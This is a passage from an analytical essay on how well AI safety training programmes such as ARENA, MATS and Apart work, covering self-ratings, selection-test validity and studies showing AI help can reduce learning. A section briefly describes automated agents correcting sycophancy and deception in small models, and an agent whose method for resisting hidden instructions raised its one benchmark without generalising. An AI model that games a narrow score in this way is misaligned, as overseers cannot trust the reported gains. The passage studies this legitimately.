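| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks of self-study | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The seventh cohort's rating for interpretability rose by 3.3 points and the eighth's by 2.7. ARENA added a lot of material between the two courses, and some people in the eighth reported getting only about halfway through the interpretability week's exercises, which may have left them less confident. But the difference could also be chance. ARENA doesn't publish how much individual gains varied. If their standard deviation was 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the two cohorts would be

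√(2²/26 + 2²/29) ≈ 0.54,

so a difference of 0.6 would be unremarkable.

### What a self-rating measures

Some people in the sixth cohort told ARENA that their ratings might understate their progress because their standards had changed as they learned. For example, someone might rate their skill at 4 before the course, discover during it how much they didn't know, and rate themselves at 6 at the end. Looking back, they might put their starting point at 2. The survey would record a gain of 2 points, but by their later standard they gained 4.

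ARENA therefore asked the seventh cohort how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth cohort, most people thought their ratings had been about right, two thought they had been too high, and a larger minority thought they had been too low. Low first ratings would make the eighth cohort's gains look slightly too big, the opposite of the sixth cohort's worry. ARENA could correct for this by asking people on the last day to rate their starting point again.

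It would still rely on people's judgement of their own ability, and the evaluations week is a reason to be wary of that. It ended with the highest average rating of the three main topics, 7.3, but participants complained that its exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Someone unsure of that difference is in a poor position to rate their own skill at designing evaluations.

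Questions about specific tasks are probably more reliable. Confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10. They had built a whole language model during the course, so they had direct experience to base this on. But they had built it with a partner and with an assistant available to help, so the rating doesn't show how many could do it alone a month later, which ARENA could test by asking them to.

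### Five weeks together or ten weeks alone

Participants in ARENA's eighth cohort estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material equally well on their own, including 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. ARENA taught this material in four weeks, excluding the project week, which the estimate also leaves out.

These are guesses about something the participants hadn't tried, and people often underestimate how long a project will take. Some would never have finished. One participant said ARENA helped mainly because it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", not because it was faster. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone.

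ARENA's exercises are free online, so people studying alone could use the same ones. Whatever time the course saved must therefore have come mostly from the lectures, assistants, other participants and office rather than the exercises. Judging the exercises would require comparing them with another use of the time, such as reading papers or starting a small research project straight away.

Participants' other answers don't show how much each part contributed. Many called pair programming the most valuable format for the material, but participants disagreed about it more than about anything else. On average, they rated the value of being in the London office at 9.4 out of 10 and their enjoyment of the exercises at 8.1, but people can learn a lot from exercises they don't enjoy. When ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, the eighth cohort mentioned skills and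 knowledge 18 times and personal connections 12 times. The sixth cohort, on a similar course, mentioned connections 14 times, confidence 13 times and skills 11 times.

### Job offers and job leads

Six people in the eighth cohort had job offers that predated the course, and six more were in the middle of a hiring process. Two of these hiring processes began because the participants were at ARENA. ARENA's report calls these two "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that would not have happened without the course, but neither person had been hired yet.

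Earlier cohorts had similar numbers. In the seventh cohort, four people were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course. In the sixth, at least two hiring processes had started because of ARENA, and one person had found a part-time role through it.

The last day of a course is too early to judge its effect on careers. Eight people in the eighth cohort were applying for jobs and another five planned to, so more may have found work since. But even a job that clearly came from the course would be weak evidence about the exercises, because talking to the many AI safety researchers in the building can also lead to an interview.

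### Research in a weekend

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, runs weekend hackathons in which teams choose a question and write a short research report. Participants get some practice at choosing a question, which they don't get from set problems. By November 2025, Apart had run 45 hackathons, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports.

Most participants probably submitted nothing. At the Bogotá site of a 2026 hackathon, 25 people produced 11 reports, about 2.3 people per report. If teams elsewhere were about the same size, the 485 reports came from about 1,100 people, less than a quarter of all participants. Figures for single events fit this estimate. An event on the risks of several AI systems interacting had over 150 sign-ups and 21 entries, and one on safety start-ups, described in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, had 101 sign-ups and 11 entries. Some people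 who signed up may never have started.

A few reports become papers. For example, two of the 21 entries on interacting AI systems led to workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew more than 500 people and 70 projects, and that the organisers then invited the top teams to present posters at a workshop.

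Apart offers the most promising hackathon teams four to six weeks of support, and then offers some of them a fellowship of four to six months. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed papers by late 2025. Even if each paper grew out of a different hackathon report, fewer than one in twenty reports led to a paper. Apart says it narrows the field deliberately so that it can concentrate its help on the strongest people and projects. The papers therefore reflect Apart's selection of teams and its months of support, as well as anything participants learned in a weekend.

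The organiser of the Bogotá site, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon before, wrote an unusually detailed account of it in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Of 179 applicants, 33 came on the first day. Most of them had never done AI safety research. Six of their 11 reports scored in the top fifth of the 216 submitted across all sites, compared with about two expected from an average site.

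Beginners can evidently write a competitive report in 48 hours, but it is less clear why this group did so well. Mentoring may have helped, since the organiser believed Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend. The 33 participants may also have been unusually keen or able, and nobody compared them with similar people working without mentors.

Thirteen of the 33 participants answered a survey before the event, 16 answered the first survey after it, and 9 answered the second. The organiser believed that most of the impact of such a weekend depends on what happens next, and arranged a reunion picnic, individual conversations and regular messages about courses and other opportunities. But the organiser was a volunteer with a full-time job and had little time to continue this follow-up.

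Apart has a similar problem on a larger scale. It counts 30 people placed at more than 20 organisations. It says it used to collect little data on people who took part at local sites, so the count may leave some out.

In a funding request from around the end of 2023, Apart Research reported that 80% of participants considered a hackathon at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Participants also reported becoming more inclined to work on AI safety, by 9 percentage points on average. The request doesn't include the number of respondents, and people who dropped out partway through may have been less likely to fill in the form.

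### What MATS alumni think helped them

MATS fellows do a research project instead of a series of exercises, so their answers make a useful comparison. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a survey that asked, among other things, how MATS had helped them. MATS published the number of mentions:

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
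| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The written summary beneath these figures contradicts them. It says that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill development less often, but skill development has the most mentions. The writer may have added categories together, since résumé and connections have 54 mentions combined, or 75 with mentors' references. But one person could presumably choose all three, so the total doesn't show that more people credited these benefits than credited skill. Skill development's lead of 32 to 30 is also too small to mean much.

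The table gives further reason to treat a good job after training as weak evidence of learning, since participants could also have got it through a better résumé or a mentor's recommendation.

Alumni who are doing well may be more willing to answer such a survey. MATS itself treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 46% of alumni had responded. Across all alumni, the figure could be as low as

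0.46 × 78% ≈ 36%

if none of the others would have agreed, or as high as 90% if all of them would have. These limits allow only for the missing answers. They don't allow for the possibility that the people who did answer were wrong about what would have happened without MATS.

### Finding people to compare

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes, including ARENA, MATS and Apart, publish about their results. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, suggested comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Programmes already have the application scores, and they could check public profiles to see who works in the field 18 months later.

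In the discussion that followed, one reader went further and proposed drawing lots among the best applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that a slightly worse choice could waste their scarce time when powerful AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that comparing past applicants would not require changing who gets a place.

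Another reader, who works on the training programme ML4Good, thought this comparison would miss what matters most. In their experience, the best three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and nobody just below the cut-off resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, so a programme may make more difference to those near the cut-off. No one has the data to decide between these views. Most cohorts are also too small to give a clear answer alone, so Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool data from several programmes.

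Such a study would measure careers. The easiest way to measure skill would be to give ARENA's participants the same kind of task before and after the course, and compare their results with those of people waiting for the next course. ARENA has run a course about every four months, and three people offered places in the sixth chose to wait for the seventh. It could offer 60 places at once and draw lots to decide who attends first. Nobody would lose a place. Participants share a few teaching assistants, so no mentor would have to accept a fellow chosen by lot.

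All 60 would spend three hours explaining a small network they had not seen before, much like one of McDougall's monthly puzzles. They would do this just before the first course and again, with a different network, on its last day. Half would start with each network, and the markers would not know who had taken the course. With 30 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

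2.8 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.72

standard deviations. That is a large effect for most kinds of teaching, but five weeks of full-time study should probably produce at least that much on a task so close to what ARENA teaches. The participants would spend 360 hours on the tasks in total, or six hours each.

People who know they will soon have a teacher may put off studying, which would make the course look more effective than it is. ARENA could address this by asking the waiting group to work through the free online exercises during the same five weeks. Any lead held by the group taking the course would then be due to the teaching, the other participants and the office. To find out what the exercises add, ARENA would need a third group to spend those weeks learning the same subject without the exercises.

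## Whether test scores predict research performance

Training programmes also have data that doesn't rely on self-ratings. Hundreds of applicants sit the same test, and mentors later rate the work of the few who get in. If the test measures something research requires, those who scored higher should tend to get better ratings.

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts of the MATS fellowship, dated 10 May 2026. Its level of detail suggests that its author had access to internal records, and its numbers of fellows and mentors for summer 2026 match MATS's published figures. But MATS's application page and its advice for applicants, *How to get into MATS*, don't mention the findings. The analysis also contradicts itself on some details. For two calculations, the summary page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, gives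 37 and 58 fellows, while the full results page gives 57 and 67.

### A coding test that predicted admission

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. One part of the analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares their scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who became fellows, with their mentors' ratings.

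For admission it uses AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. For example, if two admitted applicants scored 560 and 480, and three rejected ones scored 500, 450 and 400, the admitted applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

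Mentors rated each fellow's skill in their field, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to the programme's mission. The analysis combines the four ratings and compares the combined rating with coding scores using a rank correlation. This measures how similarly two lists order the same people, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Accepted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rank correlation with rating |
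|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

Coding test scores predicted fairly well who got in, but not how mentors later rated the people admitted. The three correlations between test scores and mentor ratings average about −0.09 when weighted by sample size, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

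The first half of this result is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers probably considered the coding score when deciding whom to admit. Even a coin toss would predict admission perfectly, with an AUC of 1, if MATS used it to decide whom to admit. The analysis also gives anyone caught cheating a score of zero, which probably raises the AUC a little.

Adding the rest of the application improved the predictions somewhat. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as independence in research. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings in the three cohorts. The accompanying text says less than 25% in every cohort, but two of these figures are higher.

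Even those figures are too high, because a calculation with many features and few people always finds some patterns by luck. With k meaningless features and n people, it will explain on average

k / (n − 1)

of the variation. The seventh cohort had at least three features and 57 fellows, so chance alone would explain about 5%. The later cohorts had at least seven. The usual correction for this lowers the three figures to about 2%, 26% and 15%.

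No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the most consistent predictor was reviewers' assessment of the applicant's publications, which helped predict both mentor ratings and later publications. This is plausible because fellows' work is much more like publishing research than taking a coding test.

### A test of research taste

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried to test research taste, a kind of judgement that people get little chance to practise on set problems. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a two-part exercise in which applicants read a scenario about nanobots and evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors in the empirical track could choose whether to use the test, and 393 applicants took it.

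The outcome was whether at least one research stream, meaning a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared agenda, ranked the applicant as someone it would like to take. The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.69. Leaving out 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools, the results by grade were:

| Grade on the test | Applicants | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
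| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

The grades closely match the outcomes, but the scores overlap a lot. *Work test score distributions* reports an average of 54.2 for applicants whom a stream ranked and 50.4 for the rest. The test's two parts have a rank correlation of 0.64 with each other, so the scores are not just noise. However, the test scores are almost unrelated (0.03) to the overall score that MATS gave applicants for research, technical and soft skills. The test therefore seems to measure something consistent that the rest of the application did not capture.

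Nobody knows yet whether that something is research taste. According to the analysis, mentors disregarded the high scores of people flagged for AI misuse, so they could evidently see the results. Some of the AUC may therefore come from mentors using the grade, as with the coding test. The fellowship ran from June to August, after the analysis, and no comparison of test scores with fellows' performance appears to be public.

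MATS has kept this kind of test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone admitted for autumn 2026, describes a 90-minute exercise about a fictional AI-related situation. Applicants had to propose hypotheses and prioritize follow-ups. The applicant thought it tested whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or giving weight to irrelevant details. An exercise like this also tests some of what an auditing game requires, and costs far less to run.

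### Why the people who got in can mislead

The analysis concludes that the coding test does not predict performance and advises MATS to drop it or rely on it less. But the analysis could compare scores with performance only for people who were admitted, and a test that is useful for choosing among applicants can fail to predict performance within that group.

A programme could admit the tenth of applicants with the highest total of coding skill and research judgement. If the two qualities are unrelated and normally distributed among all applicants, the better coders among those admitted will tend to have worse judgement, because anyone admitted with weak coding skill must have excellent judgement.

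This effect can be very large. Call the two qualities x and y, and measure them on scales where each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Their correlation is

[Var(x + y) − Var(x − y)] / [Var(x + y) + Var(x − y)].

Among all applicants, the sum and the difference both have a variance of 2, so the correlation is 0. The people admitted all have high sums, which are much closer together, and the variance of the sum falls to 17% of what it was, or 0.34. The difference is unrelated to the sum, so its variance stays at 2. The correlation among those admitted is

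(0.34 − 2) / (0.34 + 2) ≈ −0.71.

Now suppose that good coders really do tend to have better judgement, with a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants. The variances start at 2.6 for the sum and 1.4 for the difference, and selection cuts the first to 0.44. The result is

(0.44 − 1.4) / (0.44 + 1.4) ≈ −0.52.

A programme that looked only at its own fellows would conclude that good coders make worse researchers. If it then stopped testing for coding, it would lose a useful test.

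MATS did not lean on the coding score nearly as strictly as this. In the example with unrelated qualities, the coding score would have an AUC of about 0.88 for admission, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 at MATS. The distortion at MATS should therefore be smaller. A more general formula gives a rough idea of its size. If a programme admits the top tenth according to some overall impression, the correlation among those admitted is

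(r − 0.83ab) / √[(1 − 0.83a²)(1 − 0.83b²)].

Here r is the correlation between coding score and performance among all applicants, a is the correlation between coding score and overall impression, and b is the correlation between overall impression and performance. Setting a to 0.4 gives an AUC of about 0.72, close to the MATS figure. Nobody knows b, but if it were 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would shrink to 0.16 among fellows, and one of 0.1 would become −0.08.

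The average at MATS was −0.09. On these assumptions, coding skill would correlate at about 0.1 with performance among all applicants. If b were 0.7, the correlation would be nearer 0.2. Given these results, a test could help a little but is unlikely to be very useful.

In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This fits the explanation above, since the same pattern would appear if MATS accepted some strong coders despite doubts about their commitment, and some very committed people despite weak coding. The applicant for autumn 2026 may have got in on other strengths. They scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and believed that an essay had won them their interview.

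A test also predicts less well in a narrower group because the people left are more alike, as with the top security students at Birmingham. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the overall application score predicted being ranked by a stream with an AUC of 0.82 among everyone in the empirical track, but 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The first figure is higher partly because MATS used that score to decide who reached the last stage.

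The same problem affects a comparison with a test from outside MATS. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream in the summer 2026 cohort and gave some applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that scores on this task had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the overall application score. All 87 people who finished the task had already passed several rounds of selection, and both results could easily be chance. Medicine has a similar pattern. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied doctors who had been selected for five emergency medicine training programmes, and found that the factors used to select them did not correlate with their performance as interns.

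MATS could get better evidence by giving the coding test to everyone and hiding the scores from the people who decide whom to admit. Strong coders would probably still do better in other parts of the application, so some distortion would remain. MATS could also track the applicants it advances because of one high score. In the summer 2026 cohort, it advanced 14 applicants to the last stage for their coding despite low overall scores. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Fourteen people are too few to support a conclusion, but combining such applicants from several cohorts might be enough.

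MATS has so far not followed the advice to drop coding tests. For its winter 2027 cohort, applicants to the empirical track could face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, and the first stage included a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

### How good are the ratings?

A test can also seem to fail because the ratings are poor. Mentors gave four separate ratings, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that they mostly rose and fell together. A single factor, in effect a weighted average of the four, accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in four cohorts. Four unrelated ratings would give 25%. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation r, the share would be

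(1 + 3r) / 4,

so the observed shares correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises every rating they get. A mentor who likes a fellow's code may also rate the fellow's knowledge of AI safety more highly. But people who are good at one part of research may also be good at the others. Telling the two explanations apart would require a different person to rate each quality, without seeing the other ratings.

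Mentors also differ in how generously they rate. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, many see only one or two fellows and have little to compare them with, so one mentor's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of rating).

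If the coding test had a reliability of 0.8 and the mentor ratings 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19, even without selection. These values are made up, because the analysis doesn't estimate either reliability.

Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' scores for these plans correlate only weakly with mentor ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts, and almost no correlation between the plan scores and later publications. The reviewers and mentors may value different things, or one or both sets of scores may be mostly noise. Either way, a test that predicted one of these measures well would probably not predict the other.

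Experienced researchers also find it hard to spot talent early. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher who reassessed earlier ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two who went on to do best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The same person made both sets of ratings, so an independent judge might have disagreed with the first set even more.

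### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

A much larger study, from mathematics, did find that test scores predict research performance. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, counting only each person's last appearance. The olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

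Each additional point was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Someone one standard deviation above the average was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, a big difference given that only 22% of all participants did. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

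Scores also predicted research output among people who became mathematicians. In a longer 2018 version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaule looked only at the 1,023 participants with doctorates in mathematics and found that each additional point was still associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. The link was somewhat weaker, but remained, when they compared people who had competed in the same year and studied at the same graduate school.

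Test scores alone explained only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. Measuring effects of this size precisely took thousands of people, and each MATS cohort had fewer than 75 fellows.

The olympiad data also have less of the distortion that affects MATS. Countries normally choose their teams by results in earlier contests, which means weak problem-solvers rarely get in because of some other strength that will help them in research. Agarwal and Gaule followed everyone who competed, including those who left mathematics. They measured success at least 15 years later, and their measures did not depend on one mentor's opinion. Mathematical research is also closer to olympiad problems than an AI safety project is to a general coding test.

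Like other set problems, olympiad problems are guaranteed to have a solution, and contestants have to find it quickly, without books or help. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the contest doesn't test.

Factors other than problem-solving ability could explain part of the link. Teenagers who love mathematics may train harder for the contest and also be more likely to pursue careers in mathematics. Opportunities also matter, since participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score.

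A medal might also help someone's career directly, for example by getting them into a better university. In the 2018 version, Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing people just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver, although a one-point gap is little evidence of a difference in ability. A better medal made no clear difference to later doctorates, publications or citations. The estimates were imprecise, but they give no sign that medals themselves explain the link between scores and later research performance.

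Among people with doctorates in mathematics, olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, as graduates of the ten leading departments. This comparison is based on few people, since only about 0.2% of all olympiad participants won one. The medal is also limited to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which may favour people who develop early.

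*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a broader list of 126 scientific awards and five school olympiads. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize, a far higher rate than among graduates of the best universities. But former olympiad participants made up only 5% of recent prize winners. Olympiads were smaller when many of those winners were at school, but a programme that recruited only from such contests would still miss most of the people it wanted.

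The MATS and olympiad results are useful for choosing applicants but offer little guidance on how to train them. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean how well a teenager solves problems, which may reflect innate ability, practice or both. *How to get into MATS* suggests practising coding challenges for streams that screen applicants with a coding test, and practice may well raise an applicant's score and chance of admission. But neither set of results compares people who practised with similar people who did not, so neither can show that practice makes anyone a better researcher.

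## What happens to learning when AI can solve the exercise

Set exercises are useful to people without supervisors because solutions can be checked quickly. Quick checking also helps AI agents, which can try one idea after another until the score goes up. A learner can now use AI to solve many exercises correctly without learning anything from them.

### What AI systems can do

The best evidence comes from research tasks harder than most exercises. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about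 half an hour and got a score. It could also read the other agents' results.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root of the product, so a method that improved two benchmarks and left a third unchanged got zero overall.

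For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring adds to this disadvantage, because the total is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven problems, no human idea earned a valid score above zero. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that their first attempts were rarely better.

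In another comparison, which is harder to explain away, they started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's choice of direction made no measurable difference on these problems.

People had chosen the problems and the benchmarks, though, and those choices mattered. When agents worked on resistance to hidden instructions with only one benchmark to improve, their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but only 2% and −12% on two related ones.

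There is less evidence about the exercises themselves. AuditBench's AI investigator found the planted behaviour 58% of the time with its best tool, and several solvers of Jane Street's puzzles had AI help. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* describes how Chris Merck put the firm's shuffled network layers back in order. Merck used Claude Code with web search switched off so that it could not look up a solution.

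Merck scored every possible pair of layers by how well they seemed to fit together, but the scores were noisy. Only 4 of the 48 true partners ranked first, and the typical one ranked 12th. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total score, still recovered all 48 pairs. Suppose input layer A scores 10 with output layer 1 and 9 with output layer 2, while B scores 9 and 3. A fits best with 1, but that leaves B with 2, for a total of 13. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 18, so the algorithm chooses those pairs.

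To order the blocks, Merck used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. It ran on one computer while Merck tried more elaborate methods on another, and it beat all of them, including the genetic algorithms Merck used to favour. That result is worth learning, and an assistant that writes code quickly lets a person try more methods in an evening. But the account doesn't separate Merck's ideas from Claude's, so it's hard to tell what Merck could now do alone.

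### Two experiments in which AI help reduced learning

To find out what people can do alone, researchers have to test them without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

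Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is large, about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

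The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which fits the earlier findings on error management training.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
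| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, similar to the 67% for people without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked questions may have already been better programmers, and might have scored well above 67% without AI.

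The other experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without help. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some had their textbook and notes, and others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints instead of answers and supplied with the teachers' solutions.

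An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the textbook group's average marks and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Out of 100, they work out as follows:

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The textbook group had the lowest practice marks, yet did at least as well in the exam as either of the other groups. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done.

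The students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", which it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But exam marks were barely lower on problems where it tended to make logical errors, so the harm probably came more from copying than from wrong answers. The comparison between the two chatbots is less clear, because the tutor was both told to give hints and given correct solutions. In an interview for Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, stressed that the study tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions and that long-term effects need much more research.

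### Why other experiments found a benefit

Later experiments have had mixed results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems, let some participants use GPT-5, and then removed it for the last three problems. In their second and better-controlled experiment, with 585 people, participants who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems and the rest solved 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

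Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from access to AI. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the 56.3% average of those who were not. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could just about explain that difference. Some of the initial gain may be due to cheating. Leaving out students who admitted breaking the rules on the first test cuts the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15.

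*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than those who first had to read on their own, which counts against the view that learners should always struggle before getting help. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

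So AI help doesn't always harm learning, and the effect probably depends largely on the task. The undergraduates had to learn facts and ideas, which a chatbot can explain, and most used the full 35 minutes with or without AI, so delegating saved them little time. In the Trio and mathematics experiments, participants practiced by solving problems, which the AI could do for them. An alignment puzzle is more like those tasks. Someone who has AI design all the ablations for a small network gets an explanation of the network but no practice at designing ablations.

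How people use AI also matters, and randomized experiments give better evidence of this than comparisons of people who chose their own way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, for example by making it withhold answers. In four of the six, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised their later scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Fan (2026) cautions in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that researchers can assign a tool but not control how learners think while using it, since people can read hints passively or check a full answer carefully.

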